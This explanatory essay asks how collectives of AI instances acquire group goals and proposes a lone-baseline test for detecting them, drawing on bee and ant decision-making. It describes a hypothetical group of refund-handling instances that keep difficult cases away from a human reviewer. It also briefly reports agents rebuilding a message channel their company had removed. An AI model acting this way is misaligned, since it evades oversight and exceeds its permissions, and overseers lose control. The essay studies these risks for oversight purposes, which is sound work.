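# Where the goals of a collective of AI instances come from

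## Instances, collectives and what counts as a group goal

A collective of AI instances is a set of running copies of an AI model whose actions depend on one another because the copies exchange messages, share files or work in the same environment. Developers use such collectives to write software, search for information and check results. A group of copies can pursue goals that a single copy would not, even though the copies often share everything that training produced. People who oversee many copies at once need to know how this happens. Where a collective's goals come from is partly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how we define a copy and when we count an outcome as the group's rather than its members'.

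### Models and instances

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, which normally stay fixed while the model runs. A large model has billions of them. To produce text, a computer picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and applies the function again. The text so far, called the context, includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, tool outputs, messages from elsewhere and everything the model has already written.

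Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model, which is the abstract function, from two things people might mean by a copy of it. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model for a time. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Hardware is a poor unit for counting instances, since one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, while a single chip works on many conversations. A store of earlier computation connects the steps of a conversation. For each token, every attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) saves a "key", which indexes some information, and a "value", which carries it. The model retrieves the values at later tokens by matching the keys. In the open model Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st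 token draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 key-value pairs.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, instructions and memory, which is close to what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. Other units are possible. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six framings of an AI self, including the weights, the instance, the character and the collective.

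How much two instances have in common depends on what is copied. *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists the options as the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or the entire conversation so far. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a "forked" helper inherits the whole conversation, while an ordinary one starts fresh with its own context, according to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*.

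Copies of a model with the same weights and prompt still diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs for each problem and configuration. Runs on the same problem diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies because each token becomes part of the context for the next. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the grouping of requests on shared hardware still alter the arithmetic. In the simulations of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), runs of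 otherwise identical models at temperature zero diverged because each run began with different agent names and identifiers, and the interaction between agents preserved or amplified the difference.

Context seems to affect a model's preferences much more than chance does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Llama model compared 15 countries on six traits in five deployment contexts. Changing the context shifted the model's preferences significantly in 37% of comparisons, while changing the temperature did so in at most 10%.

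Copies of a model still behave very similarly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity between one model's repeated answers to the same open-ended question. In 79% of cases the average similarity exceeded 0.8, where identical answers score 1, even with settings that favour variety. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 instances began building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agreement between instances is therefore weak evidence that they influenced each other.

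### Three arrangements in use

In the simplest arrangement, copies run in parallel with no contact. An operator gives them different tasks, or gives them all the same task, and collects the results. These instances do not form a collective, however similar their output, because nothing one does changes what another does.

Instances in an orchestrator-subagent system communicate only through the orchestrator, which splits a job, starts subagents with narrower instructions and combines what they return. Each subagent has its own context and often reports back very briefly. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's full order history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens. An error or bias in the orchestrator can reach every subagent through the instructions it writes for them.

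Peers on a shared board can influence each other directly by reading and writing a common forum, task list or set of files. In Claude Code's experimental "agent teams", each teammate has a separate context and a mailbox, and can take the next free task from a shared list without waiting for the lead instance to assign it. An operator may not always know which arrangement is running. Once someone has enabled agent teams, a subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, so a team can form without a user asking for one.

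### Defining a goal by behaviour

We can't observe a group's goal directly, so it is natural to start by defining it in terms of behaviour. Philosophers of biology have worked on such a definition for decades. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) reviews Ernest Nagel's account, which gives two marks of a goal-directed system. These are plasticity, which means reaching the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence, which means keeping to that end by compensating for disturbances. The human body regulates the water content of the blood in this way, holding it at about 90%. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint similarly defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations.

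A marble in a bowl is the standard difficulty. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and it returns there when pushed, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha finds that condition obscure. For collectives, it is enough to use a rougher safeguard and check whether the outcome returns because the members change what they do or because of some fixed feature of the setting.

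A group goal is an outcome that a collective brings about across varied conditions and works to restore when it is disturbed. A member holds a goal if it pursues the same outcome when working alone. Outcomes in a collective fall into four cases. To illustrate them, suppose twelve instances answer refund requests for an online shop, with a human reviewer available for difficult ones.

- Every member holds the goal. The shop instructs all twelve to answer within an hour. When requests pile up overnight, each instance writes shorter replies until the delay is back under an hour, and an instance with a queue to itself does the same.
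- Some members hold the goal and others serve it. The shop instructs two instances to steer customers towards store credit, and these two write reply templates for a shared folder. The other ten use the templates because their instructions are to save time. If someone deletes the templates, the two write new ones. If someone removes the two, no other instance replaces the templates.
- No member holds the goal. Each instance passes difficult requests to whichever other instance has been closing them fastest, so almost none reach the human reviewer. If the shop removes the fastest instance, the reviewer's queue grows briefly, the requests move to the next fastest, and the queue empties again. An instance working alone sends its difficult requests straight to the reviewer.
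- The outcome is a mere side effect. All twelve instances query the price database on the hour and slow it down. An engineer staggers their starting times, the slowdown disappears, and no instance does anything that would bring it back.

Someone who tested the instances one at a time would find the one-hour target. They would find the preference for store credit only if they tested one of the two instances that hold it, and they would miss the diversion of cases from the reviewer.

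### The lone-baseline test

The four cases suggest a test in two steps. The tester first observes what an instance of the same model does with the same task when it has no contact with others, and compares the group with this lone baseline. The tester then disturbs the group, for instance by removing members, deleting messages or reversing the outcome, and checks whether the outcome returns and whose actions restore it. Both steps need many runs because results vary widely from one run to the next.

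Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, carried out the comparison on a large scale with 13 models. Their agents chose four from a list of 48 newly generated songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this in an "independent world", without seeing what others had chosen. In 16 separate "influence worlds" of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had already collected, and in half of these worlds the most recommended songs also stood at the top of the list. The distance of a world w from the baseline is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

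D(w) = Σᵢ p_w(i) · log [ p_w(i) / p_ind(i) ],

where p_w(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in that world and p_ind(i) its share in the independent world. D is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they separate. A second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between pairs of influence worlds run under the same conditions.

All 13 models departed significantly from their baselines, so contact changed the result. But the influence worlds also differed from one another, although they shared the same model, songs and procedure. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did, for 12 of the 13 models when the list was in random order and for all 13 when it was ranked. The groups did not keep returning to any particular song, so the results show a group effect but no evidence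 of a group goal. The groups may still tend to restore lopsided popularity itself, but testing this would require levelling the counts halfway through and seeing whether they drift apart again, which the experiment did not do.

The baseline has to differ from the group only in whether the instances have contact with each other, which is hard to arrange. Anthropic compared separate instances searching for software vulnerabilities with 45 instances that shared a forum. The separate instances of its Mythos Preview model found 21 vulnerabilities in 6.5 million tokens of work, and the group found 266 in 27 million. However, the separate instances had instructions to search only the core directories, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere, so the raw totals mix the effect of contact with the effect of different instructions. Within the core directories, the two methods used about the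 same number of tokens per vulnerability.

Disturbing a group also helps to show which outcome it is tracking when several occur together. Okasha discusses plankton that change their depth over the day. Light, oxygen and the danger from predators all vary with depth, so experimenters need an artificial lamp to show that the plankton respond to light. Similarly, a tester who had only watched the refund group might conclude that it was working towards speed. To check, the tester would have to make the human reviewer faster than any instance and see whether cases still stayed away from the reviewer.

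Okasha himself thinks that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal, and that anyone who wants to treat goals as objective facts will probably have to point to an inner representation of the end state. A definition by outcomes also overlooks goals that a system pursues but never attains, like that of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. AI instances pose a further problem, because a lone instance has no one to flatter, copy or conspire with. If such behaviour appears only in a group, the lone-instance baseline cannot show whether training had already put the disposition into the weights. The claim that no member holds the goal therefore means only that no member shows it when alone.

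The test also does not bear on consciousness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents rebuilt a message channel that the company had removed. The physicist Baronchelli (2026) argues in *AI: the swarm is here* that this kind of coordination requires neither conscious agents nor a conscious collective.

### Emergent agency, and whether it is only a manner of speaking

Group goals fall under the broader concept of emergent agency. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) call a behaviour emergent if a whole made of interacting parts exhibits it and none of the individual parts does. They distinguish this from accumulation, and they divide emergent agency into capabilities and goals. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, which is an emergent capability. For goals, they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal wherever doing so helps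 prediction. The goal of building a mound predicts the colony's behaviour well, but it would be unreasonable to ascribe that goal to a single termite. Their AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each bot is programmed only to raise engagement or filter content. Under the stricter lone-baseline test, that shift might still be a side effect. It would count as a group goal if the bots' activity brought it back after someone had reversed it. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they described the whole discussion as quite speculative.

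An old objection is that talk of group goals is only a convenient way of describing individuals. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) makes a modern version of this objection against Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Moen starts from a principle of parsimony, that one should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than one needs to understand its behaviour. Members of a group can decide what comes up for a vote, and they can misreport their judgments to get the result they prefer. If their beliefs and desires explain what the group does, there is no need to attribute a mind to the group. Moen accepts that group agency can be a useful fiction, as when theorists of international relations model states as agents to predict their behaviour.

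Most of this is compatible with group goals in the behavioural sense, which require only a pattern of recurrence and restoration, whether or not the group has a mind. The refund example can be fully explained by the rule each instance follows, which is to pass difficult requests to the fastest instance, and the presence of other instances to pass them to. But the example only partly fits Moen's account, in which individuals foresee the collective result and steer it towards what they want. No instance in the example aims to keep cases from the reviewer. An overseer persuaded by Moen would have good reason to look for the problem in the rule, and could fix it by changing one line of the instructions, but would first have to watch the instances working together to discover that there was a problem.

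## How bees and ants choose a nest without a leader

Honeybee swarms and ant colonies sometimes have to choose a new home from several candidates, and no member directs the choice. Biologists can mark and follow individual insects, so they know in unusual detail how the members' behaviour produces the group's choice. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees in a honeybee colony never visit a candidate site, and most of the others visit only one. Swarms still usually choose the best site available. Since few bees have seen more than one site, the comparison between sites must come largely from how the bees affect one another.

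### From the first scouts to a decision

A honeybee colony that has grown large enough divides in late spring or early summer. The old queen leaves with about two thirds of the workers, and a daughter queen keeps the nest with the rest. The bees that left cluster near the old hive for a few days, living on honey they brought with them. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts and search the surroundings for cavities to nest in.

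A scout that finds a cavity inspects it. Its volume, entrance size and height above the ground are among the features that matter, according to *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017). The scout then returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, a repeated circuit in which a waggling run alternates with a return phase. Other bees can learn the site's location from the dance. The better she judges the site to be, the longer she dances, so good sites get more advertising.

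The first scouts fly out more or less at random. Once dancing has built up, scouts become more likely to visit the advertised sites. Each recruit inspects the site herself and dances according to her own assessment. If one scout overrates a poor cavity, most of her recruits will find it poor and dance briefly, so support for it will fade.

Scouts also dance less for a site as time passes, even when the site has not changed. The number of waggle runs declines roughly in a straight line, according to *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016). Some researchers concluded that swarms reach agreement through an "expiration of dissent", in which every group of supporters shrinks unless it keeps recruiting, so the weaker sites drop out even if no bee changes her mind. Reina and colleagues think this explanation should be re-examined,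 because bees also stop one another from dancing. A scout that meets more opponents over time would also dance less, and an observer could mistake this for spontaneous decay.

The bees settle on a site when enough scouts have gathered there, a quorum rule covered in the next section. Scouts then make piping sounds that prompt the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm leaves.

### Stop signals

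A bee gives a stop signal by butting another bee with her head while vibrating at about 350 hertz for a fraction of a second. Biologists first knew of the signal from foraging bees. A bee that has met an attacker at a food source gives stop signals to nestmates dancing to advertise that source, and the colony then sends fewer bees there. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but each additional one makes the dancer more likely to stop.

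In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011), Seeley and five colleagues looked for the same behaviour in swarms choosing a nest. They filmed 40 dancing scouts at close range in two swarms. Forty different bees sent a total of 109 stop signals to 23 of these scouts. A sender usually followed the dancer for about three circuits before lunging at her, and dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. The team then recorded 109 dances in three more swarms to find out whether the signals caused the stopping. The signals clustered in the last few circuits, even in long dances. If signals and endings had both simply become more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have drawn many signals around their middle.

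In the main experiment, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and set up two identical nest boxes. They painted the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow, followed individual dancers with a microphone, and noted which bee delivered each signal. While a swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own, a far greater imbalance than the sizes of the two groups could explain. The imbalance disappeared once the swarm had chosen and was preparing to fly, when dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own. Stopping all dancing at that stage probably helps bring every scout back to the cluster before take-off.

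Two other swarms had only one box. If scouts use the stop signal mainly against dancers for a rival site, dancers in these swarms should rarely receive it. While the swarms were choosing, 26% of 38 dancers in the one-box swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers in the two-box swarms. While the swarms prepared to leave, the shares were 86% with one box and 77% with two, so bees in the one-box swarms were able to signal.

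The differences are clear, but they come from only four swarms. We don't know how a scout recognises a supporter of the other site. She may read the location from the dance or notice a difference in smell. She probably doesn't rely on the paint, because scouts in the earlier, unpainted swarms also received signals. The team also didn't test whether a swarm without stop signals would fail to decide, so their argument that the signals help a swarm reach agreement rests on a mathematical model.

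### Why inhibition breaks a deadlock

The model follows the proportions of scouts committed to site A (x_A), committed to site B (x_B) and uncommitted (x_U):

dx_A/dt = γ_A·x_U − α_A·x_A + ρ_A·x_A·x_U − s_B·x_A·x_B

dx_B/dt = γ_B·x_U − α_B·x_B + ρ_B·x_B·x_U − s_A·x_A·x_B

x_U = 1 − x_A − x_B

Each equation gives the speed at which support for a site changes, and it has four terms.

- **Discovery** (γ_A·x_U). Uncommitted scouts find site A on their own and commit to it at rate γ_A.
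- **Abandonment** (α_A·x_A). Supporters of A lose interest at rate α_A and become uncommitted again. The decay of dancing enters the model here.
- **Recruitment** (ρ_A·x_A·x_U). Supporters of A win over uncommitted scouts by dancing. Recruitment needs a dancer and someone to recruit, so the term multiplies the two proportions, and a larger group recruits faster.
- **Cross-inhibition** (s_B·x_A·x_B). Supporters of B give stop signals to supporters of A, who become uncommitted. They do not switch directly to B. (The original papers write β for the rate s.)

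*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) uses a value v for how good a site is. It sets the discovery and recruitment rates to v and the abandonment rate to 1/v, so scouts find and promote better sites faster and leave them more slowly. The stop-signal rate does not depend on value.

Suppose the two sites are equally good, so that all the rates are the same for both. The swarm may then settle into a deadlock, with equal support for each site and not enough for either to win. Whether the deadlock lasts depends on what happens when one site gains a small lead by chance. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the lead changes:

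d(x_A − x_B)/dt = (x_A − x_B)·(ρ·x_U − α)

The lead grows if ρ·x_U is greater than α, meaning that each supporter recruits faster than she abandons her site. Stop signals do not appear in this condition because they remove supporters from both sites at the same rate. They affect the lead indirectly, by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, which raises x_U. If nearly all scouts are committed, the larger group finds hardly anyone to recruit, and abandonment shrinks its lead. The larger group extends its lead when stop signals keep enough scouts uncommitted, because both groups then recruit in proportion to their size.

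The turning point comes when the pool at deadlock equals α/ρ. Substituting this into the equations gives Reina and colleagues' critical stop-signal rate, 4αγρ/(ρ − α)². With Pais and colleagues' rates, it becomes 4v³/(v² − 1)² for sites with v above 1.

For two sites of value 2, one site's lead grows only when more than 25% of scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, only about 8% are uncommitted at deadlock, so any lead shrinks. The uncommitted share at deadlock reaches 25% when the stop-signal rate is about 3.6. At a rate of 4, it is 26%, and any small lead grows until half of the scouts support one site and a quarter support the other. At a rate of 10, the split is 68% to 7%. Chance determines which site wins, but the swarm does equally well either way because the sites are equally good.

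This works only if scouts aim their signals at dancers for the other site. Seeley and colleagues also analysed a version in which scouts stop any dancer they meet, and there the swarm stays deadlocked between equal sites whatever the signalling rate. The larger group then stops more of its own dancers, which cancels its recruiting advantage. An older model, in which bees persuade one another to switch directly from one site to the other, also deadlocks if supporters have any tendency to lose interest. A swarm that never agrees may never take off, or may split in the air.

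The critical rate is lower for better sites. It is about 3.6 for two sites of value 2 and 0.9 for two of value 5, so a swarm with a stop-signal rate of 2 would choose quickly between the good pair but stay undecided between the poor pair. Indecision can be useful because it leaves some scouts free to keep searching. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm that had found two equally poor sites stayed deadlocked until its scouts discovered a better third site, which it then chose. If no better site turned up, scouts could signal increasingly often until the swarm chose, before its honey ran out. Pais and colleagues showed that this works in a simulation but did not show that real swarms do it.

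When sites differ in quality and inhibition exceeds a certain rate, the model has a second stable state in which the worse site wins, and an unlucky start can lead the swarm there. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) describes this as trading accuracy for stability. The paper also changes the assumption, used in the equations above, that a dancer's chance of stopping rises in proportion to the number of opponents. Seeley and colleagues suspected that a dancer instead stops once the signals she has received pass some threshold.

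The result for two sites does not carry over directly to three. Reina and colleagues proved that, with the rates Pais and colleagues chose, no amount of inhibition breaks a deadlock between three equally good sites. They found that the swarm can break the deadlock if recruitment and stop signals are both strengthened relative to discovery and abandonment, but the signalling strength it needs grows with the square of the number of equal sites. Strong signalling also makes mistakes possible even when the best site is twice as good as the others. They suggest that scouts should rely mostly on their own exploration at first and signal more as time goes on.

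It is uncertain how closely this model describes real bees. The rules for individual scouts come from observation, but the modellers chose how rates depend on a site's value. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, used the model to predict that swarms follow Weber's law, under which the smallest detectable difference between things grows in proportion to their average size. They said this prediction still needed testing, and noted that the one earlier attempt to find the law in an insect colony, with rock ants, had failed.

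### Scouts that stop checking, and scouts that stop communicating

The rate equations assume that supporters have judged their site for themselves, and it matters a great deal whether they have. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if every juror judges independently and has the same better than even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Communication weakens this independence, since jurors who talk can spread mistakes as well as information. Bees still choose well even though they communicate constantly.

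List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a simulation to find out how. A scout that is not dancing finds site j in the next period with probability

p_j(t+1) = (1 − λ)·π_j + λ·f_j(t),

where π_j is the chance of finding the site without help, f_j(t) is the proportion of bees now dancing for it, and λ is the weight that scouts give to dances. At λ = 0 they ignore dances, and at λ = 1 they go only where others send them. A scout then dances for a time equal to the site's quality multiplied by a random error, whose size depends on a parameter σ. A last parameter, μ, is the probability that she skips the inspection and dances for a length of time that has nothing to do with the site's quality.

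In the simulation, 200 scouts chose among five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Each run lasted 300 periods. Under the stricter of two criteria, a site won if it had more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up and over 20% of all scouts were dancing. The table shows how often the best site won in 250 runs when scouts always inspected sites for themselves. A scout's estimate of the best site typically falls between 8 and 12 when σ = 0.2, and between 4 and 27 when σ = 1.

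| Weight given to dances (λ) | Accurate scouts (σ = 0.2) | Inaccurate scouts (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Communication made much more difference than individual accuracy. When scouts paid little attention to dances, the swarm rarely chose a wrong site but usually chose none. With no communication (λ = 0), no clear winner emerged. Scouts that ignore dances visit all five sites equally often, so the number dancing for a site at any moment depends only on how long each bee dances. The ratio of support between the best two sites then stays at about 10 to 9, far short of two to one. When recruits follow dances, the advantage compounds. The ratio grows by about a ninth with each round of dancing and reaches two to one after about seven rounds.

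The swarm failed differently when scouts communicated but stopped checking the sites for themselves. With μ = 1 and λ = 0.8, every bee danced without regard to quality. In the run that List and colleagues describe, there was little dancing at first, then a sudden cascade of support for the second-worst site. Another site could just as easily have won. Because better sites no longer got longer dances, whichever site gained a chance lead attracted more recruits, who danced for it as long as they would have for any other. The swarm agreed about as firmly as before, but its choice no longer depended on the quality of the sites.

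In the simulation, only some scouts need to inspect sites for themselves. When List and colleagues varied μ between the extremes, the best site won consistently as long as independent assessment was not too rare. Full reliance on dances (λ = 1) also failed, because no scout ever discovered a site that others were not already advertising.

List and colleagues say their hypotheses concern the model and apply to bees only so far as the model's behaviour matches what biologists observe. They did not make real scouts dance without inspecting sites. The model also has no stop signals, which matter most when sites are equal. It works without them because its best site always has at least a small advantage that recruitment can increase.

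### A decoy that sways single ants but not colonies

Bee swarms suggest that a group can compare options that no single member has compared. Experiments with ants go further, because researchers can give the same choice to a colony and to a lone ant, whose decision serves as a baseline.

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities such as hollow acorns, and have to move when a cavity breaks. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how they choose a new nest. Scouts inspect possible nests for features including brightness, cavity height and entrance width. A scout that favours a nest returns and leads a nestmate to it, which is called tandem running, and she starts sooner if the nest is good. Once enough ants are in a nest, the recruiters begin carrying the rest of the colony there, including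 the brood and the queen. Colonies sometimes split between two nests and later reunite. Rock ants often reunite in the better nest, so the colony is once again living together in a good nest.

A decoy is an option that nobody should choose but that can change how a chooser ranks the others. Suppose nest A is dark with a wide entrance, and nest B is bright with a narrow one. Ants prefer darkness and narrow entrances, so each nest is better in one respect. A decoy might have the same wide entrance as A and be less dark than A but darker than B. It is then worse than A, but still better than B in one respect. Many animals become more likely to choose A after seeing such an option, although neither A nor B has changed. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes similar effects in honeybees and hummingbirds choosing between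 sources of nectar.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave *Temnothorax* ants a difficult choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. Isolated ants switched their preference depending on the decoy they had experienced, while whole colonies kept the same preference with or without it. A group can average out random errors, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but these colonies avoided a systematic error that every isolated ant was liable to and that averaging would have preserved.

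The likely explanation is that a colony divides the work so that most ants don't have to compare nests. An isolated ant has to visit all the nests herself, so her impression of one can affect her judgment of the next. In a colony, an ant can examine one nest and either accept it and start recruiting, or reject it and keep searching. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* shows that colonies could choose well by this rule alone. In an experiment reported by the University of Bristol, only 3% of the ants that first visited the better, more distant nest switched to the poorer one nearby. Ants that found the poorer nest first were likely to move on, and the whole colony ended up in the better nest.

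The ants don't all need to have the same standard for a nest. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* summarises work by O'Shea-Wheller and others, who found that workers spent very different lengths of time in a potential nest, which suggests that some are much harder to please than others. Their simulation showed that this variety helps a colony choose without any ant comparing nests, because a better nest satisfies a larger share of the workers that see it.

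An example with invented numbers shows how this would keep a decoy from changing the colony's choice. Suppose that 60% of the ants that visit nest A accept it, and 40% of those that visit nest B accept it. If equal numbers visit each, A starts with three recruiters for every two at B, and recruitment widens the gap. A decoy that few ants accept takes some visits away from both nests, but the starting ratio of recruiters stays at three to two. The colony's preference is this ratio of acceptances, which no ant knows or calculates. An isolated ant cannot show this preference because she accepts only one nest, after seeing them all.

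This account fits the evidence but remains partly conjecture. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* points out that ants can compare nests. A colony in which many ants visited every nest might be as susceptible to decoys as its members are. Besides cutting an ant off from others, isolation increases the number of nests she has to judge and leaves her to do alone a job that ants normally share. If this account is right, the extra nests cause the error, and an isolated ant that saw only one nest would not make it.

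The result also doesn't show that colonies are consistent in general. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011), Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues modelled groups whose members follow one another and found that the best strength of following depends on the number of options. A group whose members always follow with the same strength can therefore change its preference when someone adds or removes an option, and they argue that any group relying on such feedback will look irrational in some experiment. Sasaki and Pratt's colonies passed one test of this kind. Colony preferences also vary with experience. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which colonies came to rely more on a feature after it had been the only difference between the nests on offer. In their own tests with ten small colonies, the ants favoured the lower of two cavities when nothing else differed, although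 earlier studies had found a preference for higher ones.

A colony that chooses consistently can still choose a bad nest. Dividing up the work removes errors that come from comparing nests, but not those that each ant makes when she examines a single nest. In two of the tests by Chan and colleagues, colonies chose the darker nest almost every time, whatever its other features. If ants in general gave darkness too much weight, more of them would accept a dark but unsuitable nest, and recruitment would bring the rest of the colony to it.

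## How a quorum turns many judgments into one commitment

Recruitment and stop signals change how many scouts support each site, but a swarm also has to decide when to leave. If its members left at different times or for different places, the group would break up. Bees and ants solve this with a quorum. When enough nestmates have gathered at a site, the scouts there stop evaluating it and start moving everyone else in.

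### The cue for a swarm to leave

In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered that scouts dance for nest sites and saw that the dancing usually narrowed to one site shortly before take-off. Biologists had often assumed that scouts wait until they all agree, but 2 of Lindauer's 19 swarms took off while scouts were still dancing for two sites. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, therefore compared two possible cues. Scouts might notice that all the dances on the cluster advertise the same site, or that many other scouts are at the site itself.

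Seeley and Visscher gave four swarms, one at a time, a choice of two nest boxes on a nearly treeless island. Observers counted the bees inside and outside each box, filmed the dances, and recorded the piping that signals a swarm to prepare for flight. Piping consistently began when at least 10 to 15 scouts were at one of the boxes, whether or not the dancers agreed. In one swarm it began twice while the dancing was almost evenly divided. In another, nearly all the dances were for a single box from the start, yet piping began only when about 20 scouts had gathered there. Twice before that swarm left, piping stopped when the number of scouts at the box fell to about 10 and resumed when the number recovered. According to Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006) in American Scientist, 15 bees at a box means that roughly 150 are visiting it, because scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster.

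These counts show that crowding and piping go together, but not that crowding causes piping. To test that, Seeley and Visscher ran two trials with each of four more swarms, in an experiment they published in 2004. In one trial the swarm found a single nest box. In the other it found five identical boxes close together, so the scouts spread out among them. The American Scientist article reports that swarms took an average of 196 minutes to leave with one box and 442 minutes with five. The boxes were equally good in both trials, so the delay suggests that scouts respond to the number of scouts at one cavity and not to the total support for a location.

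The threshold is probably not a strict minimum. In the five-box trial of one swarm, piping eventually became strong although no box ever had more than 10 scouts. We don't know how a bee senses how many other scouts are there. Seeley and Visscher suggest she might see them near the lit entrance, or feel how often they bump into her.

A piping scout presses herself against one bee after another and vibrates her wing muscles for a little under a second. The other bees respond by shivering until their flight muscles reach about 35 °C, which usually takes an hour or more. The scouts keep dancing in the meantime, and they usually agree by the time the swarm takes off.

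Swarms sometimes take off before their scouts have agreed on a site. One of Seeley and Visscher's swarms left while many scouts were still visiting both nest boxes. The bees flew up on both sides of a building, the larger group moved about 40 metres and stopped, and the swarm settled again where it had started. It took off again about an hour after the first attempt and reached one of the boxes. One of Lindauer's swarms lost its queen in a similar split.

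A swarm that waited for full agreement would avoid this danger, but Seeley and Visscher point out that waiting has drawbacks too. Scouts would have to walk over the cluster and tally dances, and a single bee that kept dancing for a poor site could delay thousands of others. Meanwhile, the swarm would be exposed to rain and using up its honey.

### From leading to carrying in ants

Ants that reach a quorum change how they recruit. Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, studied the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, then called *Leptothorax*. Only a third of a colony's workers recruited during a move. These recruiters began with tandem runs and later switched to carrying nestmates, which was three times as fast. After the switch, they occasionally led tandem runs in the other direction, bringing recruiters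 back to the old nest to fetch more ants.

To find what triggered the switch, Pratt and colleagues offered colonies a single new nest and changed the number of ants inside it. Recruiters led tandem runs when the nest was relatively empty and carried nestmates when it held a quorum, which Seeley and Visscher give as about 9 to 17 ants. Because there was only one new nest, comparing new nests could not have triggered the switch.

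The ants judge the number by touch, and Pratt (2005), in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, found that they respond to how often they meet nestmates. An experimenter moved a nest's occupants behind a mesh screen, and scouts that entered just afterwards led tandem runs, as they would from an empty nest, even though the occupants' smell could still reach them. An ant seems to need about two minutes to decide whether there is a quorum, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*.

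The threshold varies between ants and between colonies. *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* reports that a scout that has already led a few tandem runs starts carrying at a smaller population than one that has led none. *Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* reports that when researchers split colonies, the smaller colonies lowered their quorum roughly in proportion to their size and took no longer to reach it.

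A quorum reduces the influence of any one mistaken scout, because each recruit inspects the nest before recruiting others to it. It also helps keep the colony together. If every scout began carrying as soon as she liked a nest, ants that had found different nests would divide the colony between them. With a quorum, carrying usually starts at one nest first and moves most of the colony before another nest can catch up. Few ants need to have seen both nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports that when experimenters placed two nests far apart, most ants had visited only one by the time the colony reached a quorum.

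However, a quorum depends on how many ants or bees are present, including any that are still undecided. Presence is a useful sign of approval only because visitors leave a poor site sooner or recruit fewer others to it. The commitment is also not always final, since rock ants sometimes redirect a move already under way when they discover a better nest.

### A formula for the switch

*Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) defines a quorum response by its shape. The probability that an animal does something depends on how many others are already doing it, and rises steeply over a narrow range of numbers. A common way to write this is

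P(x) = x^k / (x^k + T^k),

where x is the number of supporters a member detects, T is the quorum threshold and k sets how steep the rise is. When x equals T, the probability is always one half.

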